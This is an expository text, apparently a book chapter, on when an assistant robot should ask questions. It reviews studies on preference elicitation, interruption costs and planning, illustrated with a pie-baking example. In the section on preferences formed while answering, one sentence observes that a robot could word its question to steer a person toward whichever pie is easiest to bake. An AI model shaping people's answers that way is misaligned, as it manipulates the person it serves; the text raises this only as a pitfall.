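Asking only once stops working after a single change, but it is still practical for the robot to repeat the whole questionnaire. Asking during each task is best only when changes come less than about 13 tasks apart.

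The middle column is for a robot that finds out about each change at once. If the robot has stopped learning, Alice has to tell it, or it has to check from time to time. Each task before it finds out loses 5, so with a single change, repeating the questionnaire is better than asking every time only if the robot finds out in fewer than 22 tasks.

The comparison is also unfair to the robot that asks during tasks, because that robot can remember answers too. If Alice's preferences are stable and only 12 of the 20 questions ever matter, it can ask those 12 as they come up and never ask the other eight. It would need 1.5 questions in every task only if the answers didn't carry over, for example because Alice wants a different filling each day, and then a questionnaire in January couldn't supply them either. Remembering answers reduces the number of questions, and a robot can do that without a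 separate question phase. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives methods for an assistant that learns over repeated interactions by watching what the person does. It measures their success by the gap between the pair's total reward and the total that the best joint policies would have achieved in hindsight.

The case for putting a question off is weaker when the robot can reuse the answer across tasks. Suppose an answer matters in 2% of tasks and gains 4 when it does. For a single task, asking in advance gains only 0.08 on average, so the robot should wait to see whether the question comes up. Over 100 tasks, the question has an 87% chance of coming up at least once. The robot should then ask at the start if Alice's answer will stay the same and asking later would be at least 15% or so more burdensome than asking now.

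## Questions about the situation at hand and questions in the abstract

If Alice fills out a questionnaire in January, the robot can use her answers for many pies, but they may differ from the ones she would give in the kitchen. A situated question is about a choice the person faces now, with its context in view, such as "this edge is browning, shall I take the pie out?" An abstract question is about a whole class of cases, such as "how dark do you like your crust?" If a person answers one kind more accurately, the robot should consider that when deciding when to ask.

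### What an unreliable answer is worth

Suppose the robot from the earlier example is already in the hallway, where a guess between the two doors earns 10 or 0 with equal probability, or 5 on average. If Alice's answer is right with probability q, following it earns 10 × q, so the answer is worth

10 × q − 5 = 10 × (q − 0.5)

In this example, an answer that is right 75% of the time is worth 2.5, and one that is right 95% of the time is worth 4.5. Asking subtracts 3, so the robot should ask at 95% but not at 75%. Asking and not asking are equally good at 80%.

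An unreliable answer is worth less when the robot already considers one door likelier. If the robot assigns probability p to that door and Alice is right with probability q, her answer is worth 10 × (q − p) when q is above p, and nothing otherwise. For example, if p is 0.8 for the green door and Alice is right 75% of the time, hearing "white" lowers the probability of green only to 0.57, so the robot opens the green door whatever she says. If she were right 95% of the time, her answer would be worth 1.5.

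In this example, each percentage point of accuracy above 50% is worth 0.1, so the robot can compare an early question with a late one. If Alice answers an abstract question in the morning with 75% accuracy, the answer is worth 2.5. Asking subtracts 1, which leaves a net value of 1.5. If she answers a situated question in the hallway with 95% accuracy, the answer is worth 4.5, but asking subtracts 3, so the net value is also 1.5.

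The robot could instead ask the abstract question three times and follow the majority. That would raise the accuracy from 75% to 84%, but only if Alice's mistakes were independent. If she is picturing the wrong hallway, she will make the same mistake every time. The noisily rational model described earlier treats mistakes as random, so a robot that relies on it will overestimate how much repeating the question helps.

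### Preferences formed while answering

These calculations assume that Alice has a preference before the robot asks about it. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the way they put a question could reverse people's answers. They offered students pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

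The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later put a price on each bet separately. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people who choose focus more on the odds. They later argued that people often construct a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already have.

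The experiment shows that the form of a question affects the answer, but it doesn't show that questions about the situation at hand get better answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so real stakes alone don't remove the effect.

The assistance model assumes that the reward parameter θ is fixed before the robot asks its question. If Alice forms her preference while answering, that assumption is false, and the robot needs some other standard for a right answer, such as what she says about the pie after eating it. A robot that accepted any answer as correct could word its question to make her want whichever pie is easiest to bake.

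### Hypothetical and real choices

People also answer differently when their answers have no consequences. Economists have often compared the amount people say they would pay for something with the amount they pay when the money is real. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues collected 28 such studies and found that the median ratio of the hypothetical amount to the real one was 1.35. Some studies found much larger gaps.

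This kind of exaggeration can leave Alice's ranking of the pies unchanged and still lead the robot to ask too often. Suppose she says in the abstract that the right filling is worth 8 more than a wrong one, and the robot is 85% sure that she wants apple. Knowing for certain which filling she wants then seems to be worth 8 × 0.15 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 that a question subtracts, so the robot asks. If she has overstated the difference by a factor of 1.35, that knowledge is worth only 0.89, and the robot should bake without asking. The robot could correct for a consistent exaggeration by scaling her figures down, but only if it knew by how much.

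Newman (2024), in *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, raises a similar concern about household robots. Designers often show people an abstract situation with several possible solutions and ask which they would prefer. Newman argues that the answers may not match what people want during the task, and that they miss preferences that change because of the collaboration. For example, a person may discover that she wants the plates on the left only when she sees where the robot has put the glasses.

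Newman's alternative is to learn from what people do during a task. In one of his simulations, a robot puts away dishes, a simulated person moves any that are in the wrong place, and the robot updates its estimate of her preferences after each correction. When her preferences changed partway through, Newman's method did better immediately after the change than the methods he compared it with. The simulation shows that a robot can use this kind of evidence, but it can't show whether real people's answers outside a task differ from their choices inside it, because Newman specified the simulated person's preferences. None of the five main contributions he lists for the thesis is a comparison of that kind.

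### Telling the person what the robot is facing

A person near the robot may not understand its situation. Someone in a corridor, for example, may not know where a robot is trying to go or what its sensors have detected. The robot can add up to four kinds of information to its question: what is around it, its best guess, how unsure it is, and what its sensors have detected.

Researchers tested combinations of these in two experiments where a hidden operator controlled the robot. In one, a toy robot asked people about the shapes of blocks. In the other, a mobile robot asked people where it was. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both, outperforming the one that specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted would be best. An experimenter can check the answers to these questions, unlike the answer to which pie someone would like. The results therefore support giving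 people context, but it is an inference that context would improve answers about preferences by as much.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, studied what a robot should say when it needs a person to show it something again. A demonstration can vary in some respect because the person doesn't care about it or because she was paying attention to something else. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own level of attention, β:

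P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁ × w₁ × Φ₁(ξ) + β₂ × w₂ × Φ₂(ξ) + …)

If β₂ is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever the feature weight w₂ is. For example, if Alice's pies contain very different amounts of sugar, the robot cannot tell from the pies alone whether she is indifferent to sugar or wasn't measuring it.

Their robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then names the feature, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues tested this kind of request with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a tabletop. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's learned behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the full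 range of rewards among the test trajectories.

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Carried the mug in the way it had learned so far | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Naming the feature worked significantly better than either alternative, but only by about 4% of the range. Watching the robot's mistakes was no more useful than getting no guidance, so seeing the situation was not enough for people to work out what the robot needed.

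The main comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording. When the robot had named a feature, the learning method also gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations, which it did not do in the other two conditions. The robot also always named the right feature, whereas a robot that has to find the gap itself will sometimes get it wrong. The researchers told participants which four aims to pursue, such as keeping the mug upright, and reminded them before each condition. The experiment therefore measured how well people convey assigned preferences, and it provides little evidence about how they find out what they want.

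### Questions that are easy to answer

A question can also fail because its options are too similar. The theory in the previous section predicts that people find questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) tested this prediction in *Asking Easy Questions*.

Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. In each experiment, each person saw 30 pairs of trajectories in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each pair. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three experiments. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions.

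This is good evidence about how easy the questions were to answer, but only indirect evidence about how accurate the answers were. Bıyık and colleagues could count wrong answers only for simulated people, whose true preferences they had set and whose mistakes followed the noisily rational formula. For real people, they had no known right answers to compare against. Participants liked the resulting behaviour better, which suggests that their answers had been more useful, though the questions may simply have covered more important differences.

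The simulated people made fewer wrong choices when they could also reply "about equal". With that option, Alice wouldn't have to invent a preference between two crusts that look the same to her. The robot would still learn from her reply that the difference hardly matters.

### What a question gives away

Alice's answer also depends on what she thinks the robot already knows. Suppose the robot has learned that she wants apple pie and is unsure only about the sugar. If it shows her a sweet apple pie and a sour cherry pie, she may think it has forgotten that she wants apple and choose the apple pie to remind it. The robot would then take her choice to mean that she wants more sugar. Showing her two apple pies with different amounts of sugar would avoid the confusion.

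Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, built this idea into the choice of question. They assume that people judge what a robot has learned by looking at its last few questions: whatever stays the same across the options seems settled, and whatever varies seems uncertain. Their robot picks the question with the highest value of

information gain + λ × b_H(z)

where z summarizes what the robot has actually learned, b_H(z) is the probability that the person would assign to z after seeing the question, and λ sets how much the robot cares about being understood. At λ = 0 the robot considers only information gain.

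In an online survey, 50 people watched videos of a robot's questions and correctly judged which preferences it was still unsure about. Another 50 people saw questions that varied either one uncertain preference or both at once, and did about equally well with either kind.

Habibian and colleagues then ran two experiments with a real robot arm, with ten people in each. In the first, people taught it three tasks, such as stacking dishes, by answering eight questions per task. They rated the new method's questions as easier, more focused and more revealing than those chosen by information gain alone, but rated the learned behaviour about the same for both methods. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a real difference in behaviour. The statistical test used about 80 ratings from these ten people. If it treated each person's ratings as independent of one another, it made the results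 look more certain than they are.

In the second experiment, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to a limit of 12 questions. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four. When it chose questions by information gain alone, people answered all 12 because they never became confident in it. With the new method, which showed people what the robot had learned, they stopped after about six.

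Some participants said they did not know which part of a question to focus on when one option was better in one respect and worse in another. Habibian and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future work, that a robot should vary one preference at a time when its questions are meant to gather information, and can vary several when they are meant only to show what it has learned.

### The case for asking in the abstract

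When people choose their own questions, they often go for general ones. In 2012 Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz compared three types of question that a robot could ask while learning a task, and Georgia Tech (2012) gave an example of each:

- A label query asks about one case: "Can I pour salt like this?"
- A demonstration query asks the person to show something: "Can you show me how to pour salt from here?"
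- A feature query asks about a general rule: "Can I pour salt from any height?"

Cakmak and Thomaz first asked volunteers to play the part of a robot learning a simple task from a human instructor. About 82% of the volunteers' questions were feature queries. In a second experiment, people taught a robot called Simon and rated its questions, and 72% called the feature queries the smartest. These ratings don't measure how accurately people answer the questions. But the feature query is the most abstract of the three kinds of query, so the results count against a rule that questions should always be about the case at hand.

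A general rule also applies to more cases. If Alice says that height doesn't matter, the robot never has to ask about a particular height. But a wrong rule spoils every pie until someone corrects it, whereas a wrong answer about a single pie affects only that one.

Someone in the middle of a task may also answer in a hurry. In the hallway example, Alice's answer is worth 4 if she would be right 90% of the time with a few minutes to think, but 2 if she would be right 70% of the time while busy. The advantage of seeing the situation would have to make up that difference.

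She may also give too much weight to the present. If the robot asks at six o'clock, when she is hungry, she may tell it to take the pie out early, even though on a calm morning she would have told it never to serve a pale crust. In the basic model, she has a single reward function that doesn't change between morning and evening, so the model provides no way to decide which answer should count.

Work the robot has already done can also affect Alice's answer. Suppose she would enjoy cherry pie slightly more than apple, by 1, but the apples are already in the dish and swapping them would lose 2. "Leave the apples" is then the right answer for today's pie, but if the robot records that she prefers apple, it will bake the wrong pie next week. To avoid this, it has to include the state of the kitchen in its model of how she answers. People also sometimes stick with a choice because of the effort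 already spent on it, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. Alice might then keep the apples even when swapping them would be worthwhile, and her answer would be wrong for today's pie too.

The wording of a question can plant an idea, whether or not the person is in the middle of a task. *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which interviewers mentioned objects that had not been in a scene and later asked witnesses about them. Misleading questions from people lowered the accuracy of the witnesses' recall by 40%, but the same script had no effect when a small humanoid robot delivered it. The witnesses were recalling facts, so we can only guess that a robot would have the same advantage when asking about preferences.

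### The comparison that is still missing

In the robot experiments, researchers varied the information given with a question, the type of question, how it was chosen and the guidance that came with a request, and compared the results directly. No experiment described here asked people the same preference question both before and during a task and then checked which answer led to a better result. The claim that people answer more accurately in the moment is inferred from research on hypothetical choices and from the benefits of giving people context. The claim that people answer worse in the moment, because they are busy or influenced by finished work, is also an inference for assistants.

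A direct test would be simple. Researchers could ask one group that morning which pie they would prefer, and ask another group when the robot reaches for the fruit. The robot would follow each person's answer, and researchers would ask afterwards whether she would rather have had the other pie. If the true accuracies were 75% and 95%, about 50 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference with one question per person. The robot experiments by Bıyık, Habibian and Merker and their colleagues had 10 to 15 people each, though each person answered or demonstrated many times.

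Some questions combine the two approaches. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes a household robot that uses a language model to phrase its questions. The model is instructed to fit each question to what the person is doing, ask about only one thing, and seek knowledge that will be useful later. One example is "Is there anything special I should know about cleaning this cup?" The person has the cup in front of her, but her answer can apply every time the robot washes it. Similarly, the robot could ask Alice how dark she likes her crust while she is looking at a pie, and then ask about a particular pie only when her rule doesn't seem to fit it.

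## What an interruption costs the person

So far each question has reduced the reward by a fixed amount, usually 1. In practice the amount depends on what the person is doing when the question arrives. If Alice is standing in the kitchen, saying "apple" takes her a few seconds. If she is writing a report, she also has to stop and then remember where she was, and she may be annoyed enough to ignore the robot's next message. The interruption cost therefore includes reading and answering the question, leaving and resuming other work, stress, and a lower willingness to help next time.

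### Slower work or more stressful work

Conard and Marsh (2010), in *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, timed 110 students on a 100-piece jigsaw puzzle to measure how much interruptions slow people down. One group worked without a break. An experimenter interrupted a second group once, for a four-minute word search, and a third group four times, for one minute each.

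Not counting time spent on the word search, the puzzle took 20.1 minutes without interruptions, 25.3 with one and 26.1 with four. A single four-minute interruption delayed the students by about nine minutes, including the interruption itself. Conard and Marsh write that both interrupted groups were significantly slower than the uninterrupted group, but the markings in their table suggest that this was true only of the group with four interruptions. The students hardly seemed to mind, as average stress on a five-point scale rose from 1.6 without interruptions to 2.2 with four.

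*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found almost the opposite. The researchers asked 48 people to play a manager answering emails while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. Some questions were on the same topic as the emails, such as how many employees were in that day. Others were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party. Each person also answered one set of emails without interruptions.

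| Average | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the emails about 10% faster when the supervisor kept interrupting, again not counting the time spent on the interruptions, and they did so without making more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. The emails were also shorter, but only by 4 to 7%. The results may differ between the experiments because people can write a shorter email but can't leave pieces out of a jigsaw.

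An assistant that judged its questions by how quickly Alice got through her emails would conclude that it was helping her. To detect her stress, it would have to ask her or look for other signs. Questions on the same topic were no less stressful than the others, so the assistant shouldn't assume that a question about dessert is harmless because Alice is already planning the dinner. But the supervisor's questions didn't help anyone answer the emails, and a question that Alice would soon have had to consider anyway might bother her less.

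### Waiting for a better moment

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether a computer can make an interruption less unpleasant by choosing when it happens. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the boundaries most people agreed on would be good moments to interrupt, and that the middle of a step would be a bad one.

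Sixteen people then corrected documents, summarized video clips and searched for publications on the web. During most tasks, a window filled the screen with the opening of a news story, and they had to pick a title for it before going on. The predicted best moments to interrupt were when they had just finished a correction, or had written the summary but not yet saved it. The predicted worst were while they were typing a correction or watching the clip. Each person was also interrupted at random moments and did some tasks without interruption.

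Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, frustration 49% higher and time pressure 55% higher. People also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. The paper's introduction describes the annoyance result as a 56% reduction, but annoyance was only 36% lower at the best moments than at the worst. Here too, timing affected people's ratings but made no significant difference to how long the tasks took.

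With 16 people, the experiment gives better evidence for avoiding the worst moments than for searching for the best. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but the two differed significantly only in ratings of time pressure. Some of the harm at the worst moments came from the display, because the window covered the video and many people turned down the sound to read the news story. A small note in a corner of the screen might have annoyed them less.

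Bailey and Konstan (2006) reason that people have attention to spare between finishing one task and starting the next. If Alice is halfway through an email, the robot can wait a minute for her to send it. Waiting usually delays the pie only slightly, and she doesn't have to remember how her sentence was going to end.

### Estimating the cost from signs of attention

The robot can't observe Alice's attention directly, but it may have clues. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, describe a system for deciding when to tell someone about a new email. It estimates what the person is doing from her calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office and her use of the keyboard and mouse. It then averages over the possibilities:

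expected cost = Σ P(F | evidence) × C(F)

F is the person's state of attention, such as writing or casual conversation, and C(F) is the cost of alerting her in that state. The system sends the alert if the expected cost is less than the benefit of her seeing the message now instead of when she would have looked anyway.

An assistant can treat its questions the same way. Suppose a robot has left a question on Alice's phone. She will probably look at it in 20 minutes, and each minute of delay causes a loss of 0.1, so making the phone ring now would avoid a loss of 2. The ring itself causes a loss of 3 if Alice is concentrating and 0.5 if she isn't. She has been typing steadily, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to her concentrating. The expected loss from ringing is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.25, which is more than 2, so the robot should not ring. If she then stops typing and starts chatting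 to a colleague, the probability might fall to 0.2 and the expected loss to 1, in which case the robot should ring.

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, Horvitz and Apacible (2003) estimated C(F) by asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind of disruption. Two office workers also watched videos of themselves at work and labelled each period as having a high, medium or low cost of interruption. A program learned to predict these labels from computer activity, calendars, sound and video.

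The program chose the right label 73% of the time for one worker and 64% for the other. Always guessing each worker's most common label would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. With computer activity alone, the program was right 64% and 60% of the time, so it didn't depend much on the camera and microphone. But a model trained on one worker and tested on the other was right only 28% or 32% of the time, which was worse than guessing the most common label.

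Even the better figures may be too high. Horvitz and Apacible cut the recordings into two-second pieces and picked the test pieces at random. The first worker's recordings had 9,384 pieces but only 202 changes of label, so nearly every test piece came from the same stretch of work as some of the training pieces. Predicting a new day's work would have been a harder test.

*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a later system that asked people directly whether they were busy. From time to time, the system played a harp sound and showed two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". It learned to predict four people's answers with 70 to 87% accuracy. Horvitz and colleagues don't say how often each person was busy, so it is hard to tell how much better this is than always guessing the same answer. To learn this, the system also had to interrupt people hundreds of times, which they found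 "somewhat annoying".

The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes research by Rosenthal and colleagues that also found phone users differed widely, from those who didn't mind interruptions at work to those who considered them seriously disruptive. An assistant that is new to Alice therefore has to start with a rough guess about how much interruptions bother her and adjust it based on how she responds.

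### Whether people will help again

People who get too many questions can stop answering. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, studied this online with 140 people, who each controlled a technician in a simulated office. They walked from room to room fixing computers and lost points for arriving late. Each person met a delivery robot 20 times, and the robot asked for directions at between 20% and 100% of these meetings, depending on the person's group. To help, the technician had to lead the robot to the room it was looking for.

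People led the robot to the right room after 29.3% of its requests. They clicked "Can't Help" after 21.3% and ignored 45.3%, and in the remaining cases they helped by mistake or led it to the wrong place. Nanavati and colleagues then fitted a formula for the probability of help:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90 × b − 8.60 × b × ρ

Here h measures how helpful the person is in general, with 0 as the average, and b measures how busy she is, with 0 for someone on a break. ρ is the share of the last five meetings at which the robot asked. For a person of average helpfulness, the formula gives these probabilities:

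| How busy the person is | Robot asks at one meeting in five | Robot asks at every meeting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On a break (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help as well (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough time for her own task (b = 1/3) | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests made busy people less willing to help but did not affect the willingness of people on a break. Suppose a robot meets someone 20 times when she has just enough time to help. If it asks 4 times, it can expect help about once, and if it asks all 20 times, about twice. The 16 extra requests produce only 1.2 more instances of help, or about 7% per request.

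A fixed penalty per question doesn't capture this effect. A robot that subtracts the same amount for every request and assumes a 24% chance of help each time will keep asking, because its calculation leaves out how each request lowers the chance of help later. To account for this, the robot's state has to include how often it has asked. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the chance of help in the raw data didn't fall steadily as requests became more frequent, and the formula smooths this out.

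Differences between people mattered even more. According to the formula, a person on a break would help 92% of the time if they were one standard deviation above average in helpfulness, and 8% of the time if they were one below. Some participants thought giving the robot directions was the job of whoever was responsible for it. One felt sorry for the robot because "We've all been the new girl once."

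Stephanie Rosenthal and Manuela Veloso had earlier studied a physical robot in offices. Nanavati and colleagues report that office workers in Rosenthal's survey were less willing to help a robot that asked more often, and that 37% of office occupants noticed a robot seeking help but did not interact with it. Rosenthal's planning method assigned each person a level of "availability" and assumed the robot had this information in advance. A robot using this method could avoid an unhelpful person, but the method did not separately represent whether a helpful person was busy that afternoon.

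In a second experiment, Nanavati and colleagues compared a robot that used the whole formula with two simpler ones. One ignored differences between people, and the other ignored how busy people were and how often it had asked. The robots earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points for each request. Each of the 100 participants interacted with the full version and one of the simpler ones.

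| Average per person | Full formula | Ignores differences between people | Ignores busyness and past requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 7.8 | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| Times helped | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Requests without help | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Total reward | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The full version earned about 1.5 times as much as the others, partly by asking less often. One participant wrote that the robot stayed away after being told no, and another that it chose moments when they were on a break. The robot did not reach significantly more of the right rooms, so the clearest gain was that it bothered people less.

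A robot that follows this policy will keep going back to the people it has learned are helpful. Nanavati and colleagues worry that this could place most of the burden on women, who tend to be more helpful or are expected to be. They suggest penalizing repeated requests to the same person. Some participants also would help only if the robot learned from their help, which it didn't. If that attitude is common, Alice will be more patient with an assistant that remembers her answers than with one that asks the same thing every week.

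### Asking several questions at once

If much of the burden comes from breaking into someone's work, the robot can reduce it by asking several questions in one interruption. Suppose each interruption adds 3 units of burden and each question adds another 0.5. Asking four questions together adds 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 units, while asking them separately adds 4 × 3.5 = 14.

But the robot may not need all four answers. If it needs each one with probability p and asks separately when the need arises, the expected cost is 14p, which is less than the cost of 5 for asking all four together when p is below about 0.36. So the robot should ask all four together at the start if it will probably need most of the answers, and separately if it will probably need none or one.

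Combining the two is often better than either, with the robot waiting until it needs one of the answers and then also asking the questions that may still come up. Adding a question to the same interruption costs 0.5, while leaving it out risks a separate interruption costing 3.5. So the robot should include the question if the chance of needing the answer is above 0.5/3.5, or one in seven. The table assumes that the four needs are independent and that the robot discovers them one at a time.

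| Chance of needing each answer | Ask all four at the start | Ask each one when needed | Wait for the first need, then ask all that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.36 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 11.2 | 4.9 |

The combined plan never costs more than asking everything at the start, but it does need Alice to be reachable later.

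Horvitz and colleagues use a similar calculation for emails. They add up the benefits of all the messages in an alert and subtract the cost of one larger interruption. They warn that the sum can be too high if several messages are about the same thing. Questions can overlap too. If Alice says that none of her guests eat dessert, the robot no longer needs to ask about nuts.

The saving depends heavily on the fixed cost of 3, and the jigsaw experiment gives a reason to doubt that every interruption has one. Including time spent on the word search, one long interruption delayed the students by about 9.2 minutes and four short ones by about 10. If Alice's costs were 9.2 for one batch and 2.5 for each separate question, asking separately would be better until p reached 0.92. The students' times varied a lot, so four short interruptions could still be several minutes worse than one long one, but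 the data rule out an extra five minutes for each short interruption. Conard and Marsh had no group with a single one-minute interruption, so their results can't show whether the first interruption causes most of the delay.

Four interruptions may still be worse than one in other ways. The students interrupted four times found it harder to get back into the puzzle than those interrupted once. If Alice counts requests the way the office workers seemed to, four questions in one message may also annoy her less than four separate messages, although none of these experiments tested that.

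### When too few questions cost more

An assistant that never asks interrupts no one, but the person then has to check its work and repair its mistakes. *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how many mistakes a few requests can prevent. It trains a separate policy to decide when a simulated robot should ask an expert for help. With 13% expert help, the robot's success rate at finding a given object rose from 52% to 86%. On a harder task, putting a room back in order, it rose from 7% to 90.4% with 39% help.

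In the first task, a robot that never asked for help would fail 34 more times in every 100 attempts. Whether that is worse than having to answer its requests depends on the person. Someone supervising a single robot might be happy to help, while someone with ten robots might prefer to let a few of them fail. Singh and colleagues designed their policy to adapt to such preferences without further training.

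Checking can be a burden even when the assistant has made no mistake. The earlier rule was to ask first if c is less than (1 − p) × k, the chance of a wrong guess times the cost of a correction. That assumes Alice notices a mistake without any effort. Suppose instead that she has to leave her desk and look in the kitchen, which costs v, and that she wouldn't bother if the robot had asked her. Then it should ask first if

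c < v + (1 − p) × k

With c at 1, p at 0.9 and k at 5, under the old rule the robot should not ask, because the expected cost of a correction is only 0.5. If checking adds a cost v of 0.6, the expected cost of silence rises to 1.1 and the robot should ask. If Alice would look in the kitchen anyway, v drops out and the old rule is right again.

A quiet assistant can also cause interruptions. If Alice doesn't trust the robot to ask when it is unsure, she may stop writing her report three times to check on it. She can choose when to get up, so she may avoid the worst moments, but each check still interrupts her work. None of the interruption experiments above would have counted these checks, because they measured only interruptions that came from someone or something else.

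All of these studies also predate the language-model agents that now work for long stretches while their users do something else. The news stories and word searches in the older experiments were unrelated to anything the participants wanted. A person who has just given an agent a job has a reason to welcome its questions, at least the first few, so she may be less annoyed than those experiments suggest. But she may have turned to other work by the time a question arrives, and leaving and resuming that work takes effort even when the question is useful.

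## Planning methods that choose between questions and actions

The one-question formula assumes that the robot acts on the answer and asks nothing more. A planner can instead compare whole courses of action, such as making the dough, watching what Alice does, and then asking her only if the filling is still unclear.

### The Bellman equation with questions

The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation by the values of the situations that can follow it. For an assistant, a situation is the visible state s together with the belief b:

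V(s, b) = max_a { Σ b(θ) × R(s, a, θ) + Σ P(s′, y | s, b, a) × V(s′, b′) }

The first sum is the expected reward from the action itself. The second runs over every next state s′ and observation y. Here y is anything the robot sees Alice do or hears her say, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after y. V is 0 once the episode is over.

Questions are among the actions a. For a question q, which costs c and leaves the kitchen as it was, the expression in braces becomes

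−c + Σ P(y | b, q) × V(s, b_y)

A backup calculates V for one situation from the values of later ones. Suppose the robot has not started the dough and Alice is in the kitchen. While the robot works, she may take out the fruit she wants, stay without giving any hint, or leave for the day. The chance of each is the same whichever of the three fillings she wants, so only seeing the fruit changes the robot's belief.

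| What happens while the robot makes the dough | Chance | Best next step | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice takes out the fruit she wants | 0.30 | Bake that pie | 10 |
| She stays but gives no hint | 0.65 | Ask, then bake | 9 |
| She leaves without giving a hint | 0.05 | Bake an apple pie | 6 |

Making the dough is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.65 × 9 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.15. Asking now is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The robot should therefore start on the dough, and V for this situation is 9.15.

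A robot that used the one-question formula would put 6 instead of 9 in the middle row, value the dough at 7.2 and wrongly ask at once. When acting ended the episode, the only error the short-sighted rule could cause was making the robot stop asking too soon, but when the robot can work between questions, the rule can also make it ask too early.

### Why exact planning breaks down

An exact planner needs V for every belief, not just the current one. It builds conditional plans, each made up of a first action and what to do after each possible observation. Each plan has one value per candidate reward. For instance, once the dough is ready, "bake an apple pie" is worth 10, 2 and 2 under the apple, blueberry and cherry rewards, while "ask, then bake" is worth 9 under all three. For any belief, the planner weights each plan's values by the belief's probabilities, adds them up, and picks the plan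 with the highest total.

The difficulty is that the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. With four actions and three possible observations, there are 256 plans of two steps, about 67 million of three steps and about 10^24 of four. A planner can discard any plan that isn't the best for any belief, but it often has to generate a great many of these plans first.

These figures assume that Alice follows a fixed rule. If she adapts to the robot, as in the full assistance game, the planner also has to decide what she would do for each filling. With four possible actions and three fillings, she has 4³ = 64 possible rules, and with ten fillings she has about a million. The planner must combine each rule with every action the robot could take.

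Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this second source of growth. The planner works backwards from the end of the task, so when it considers a plan for the robot, it has already settled how the robot would respond to each thing Alice might do. Alice knows which filling she wants and can see the kitchen. The planner can therefore take each filling in turn and find her best action, which means 3 × 4 = 12 comparisons instead of 64 rules. In symbols, the value of the robot's plan σ is

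α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ × max_{a_H} Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) × α_{v(a_H)}(s′)

Here s includes θ, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, T is the probability of reaching s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The robot follows the plan v(a_H) after seeing a_H.

Malik and colleagues prove that this keeps the solution optimal, because the planner never discards the human's best action. The method also works when the human is only noisily rational, if the planner replaces the maximum with an average over her likely actions.

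They tested the method on a cooking task in which a person and a robot add ingredients and the person can't say which recipe she wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard exact method took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory at four recipes, while theirs handled six in 0.3 seconds. They also built the idea into approximate planners, which solved a problem with about 10^10 states.

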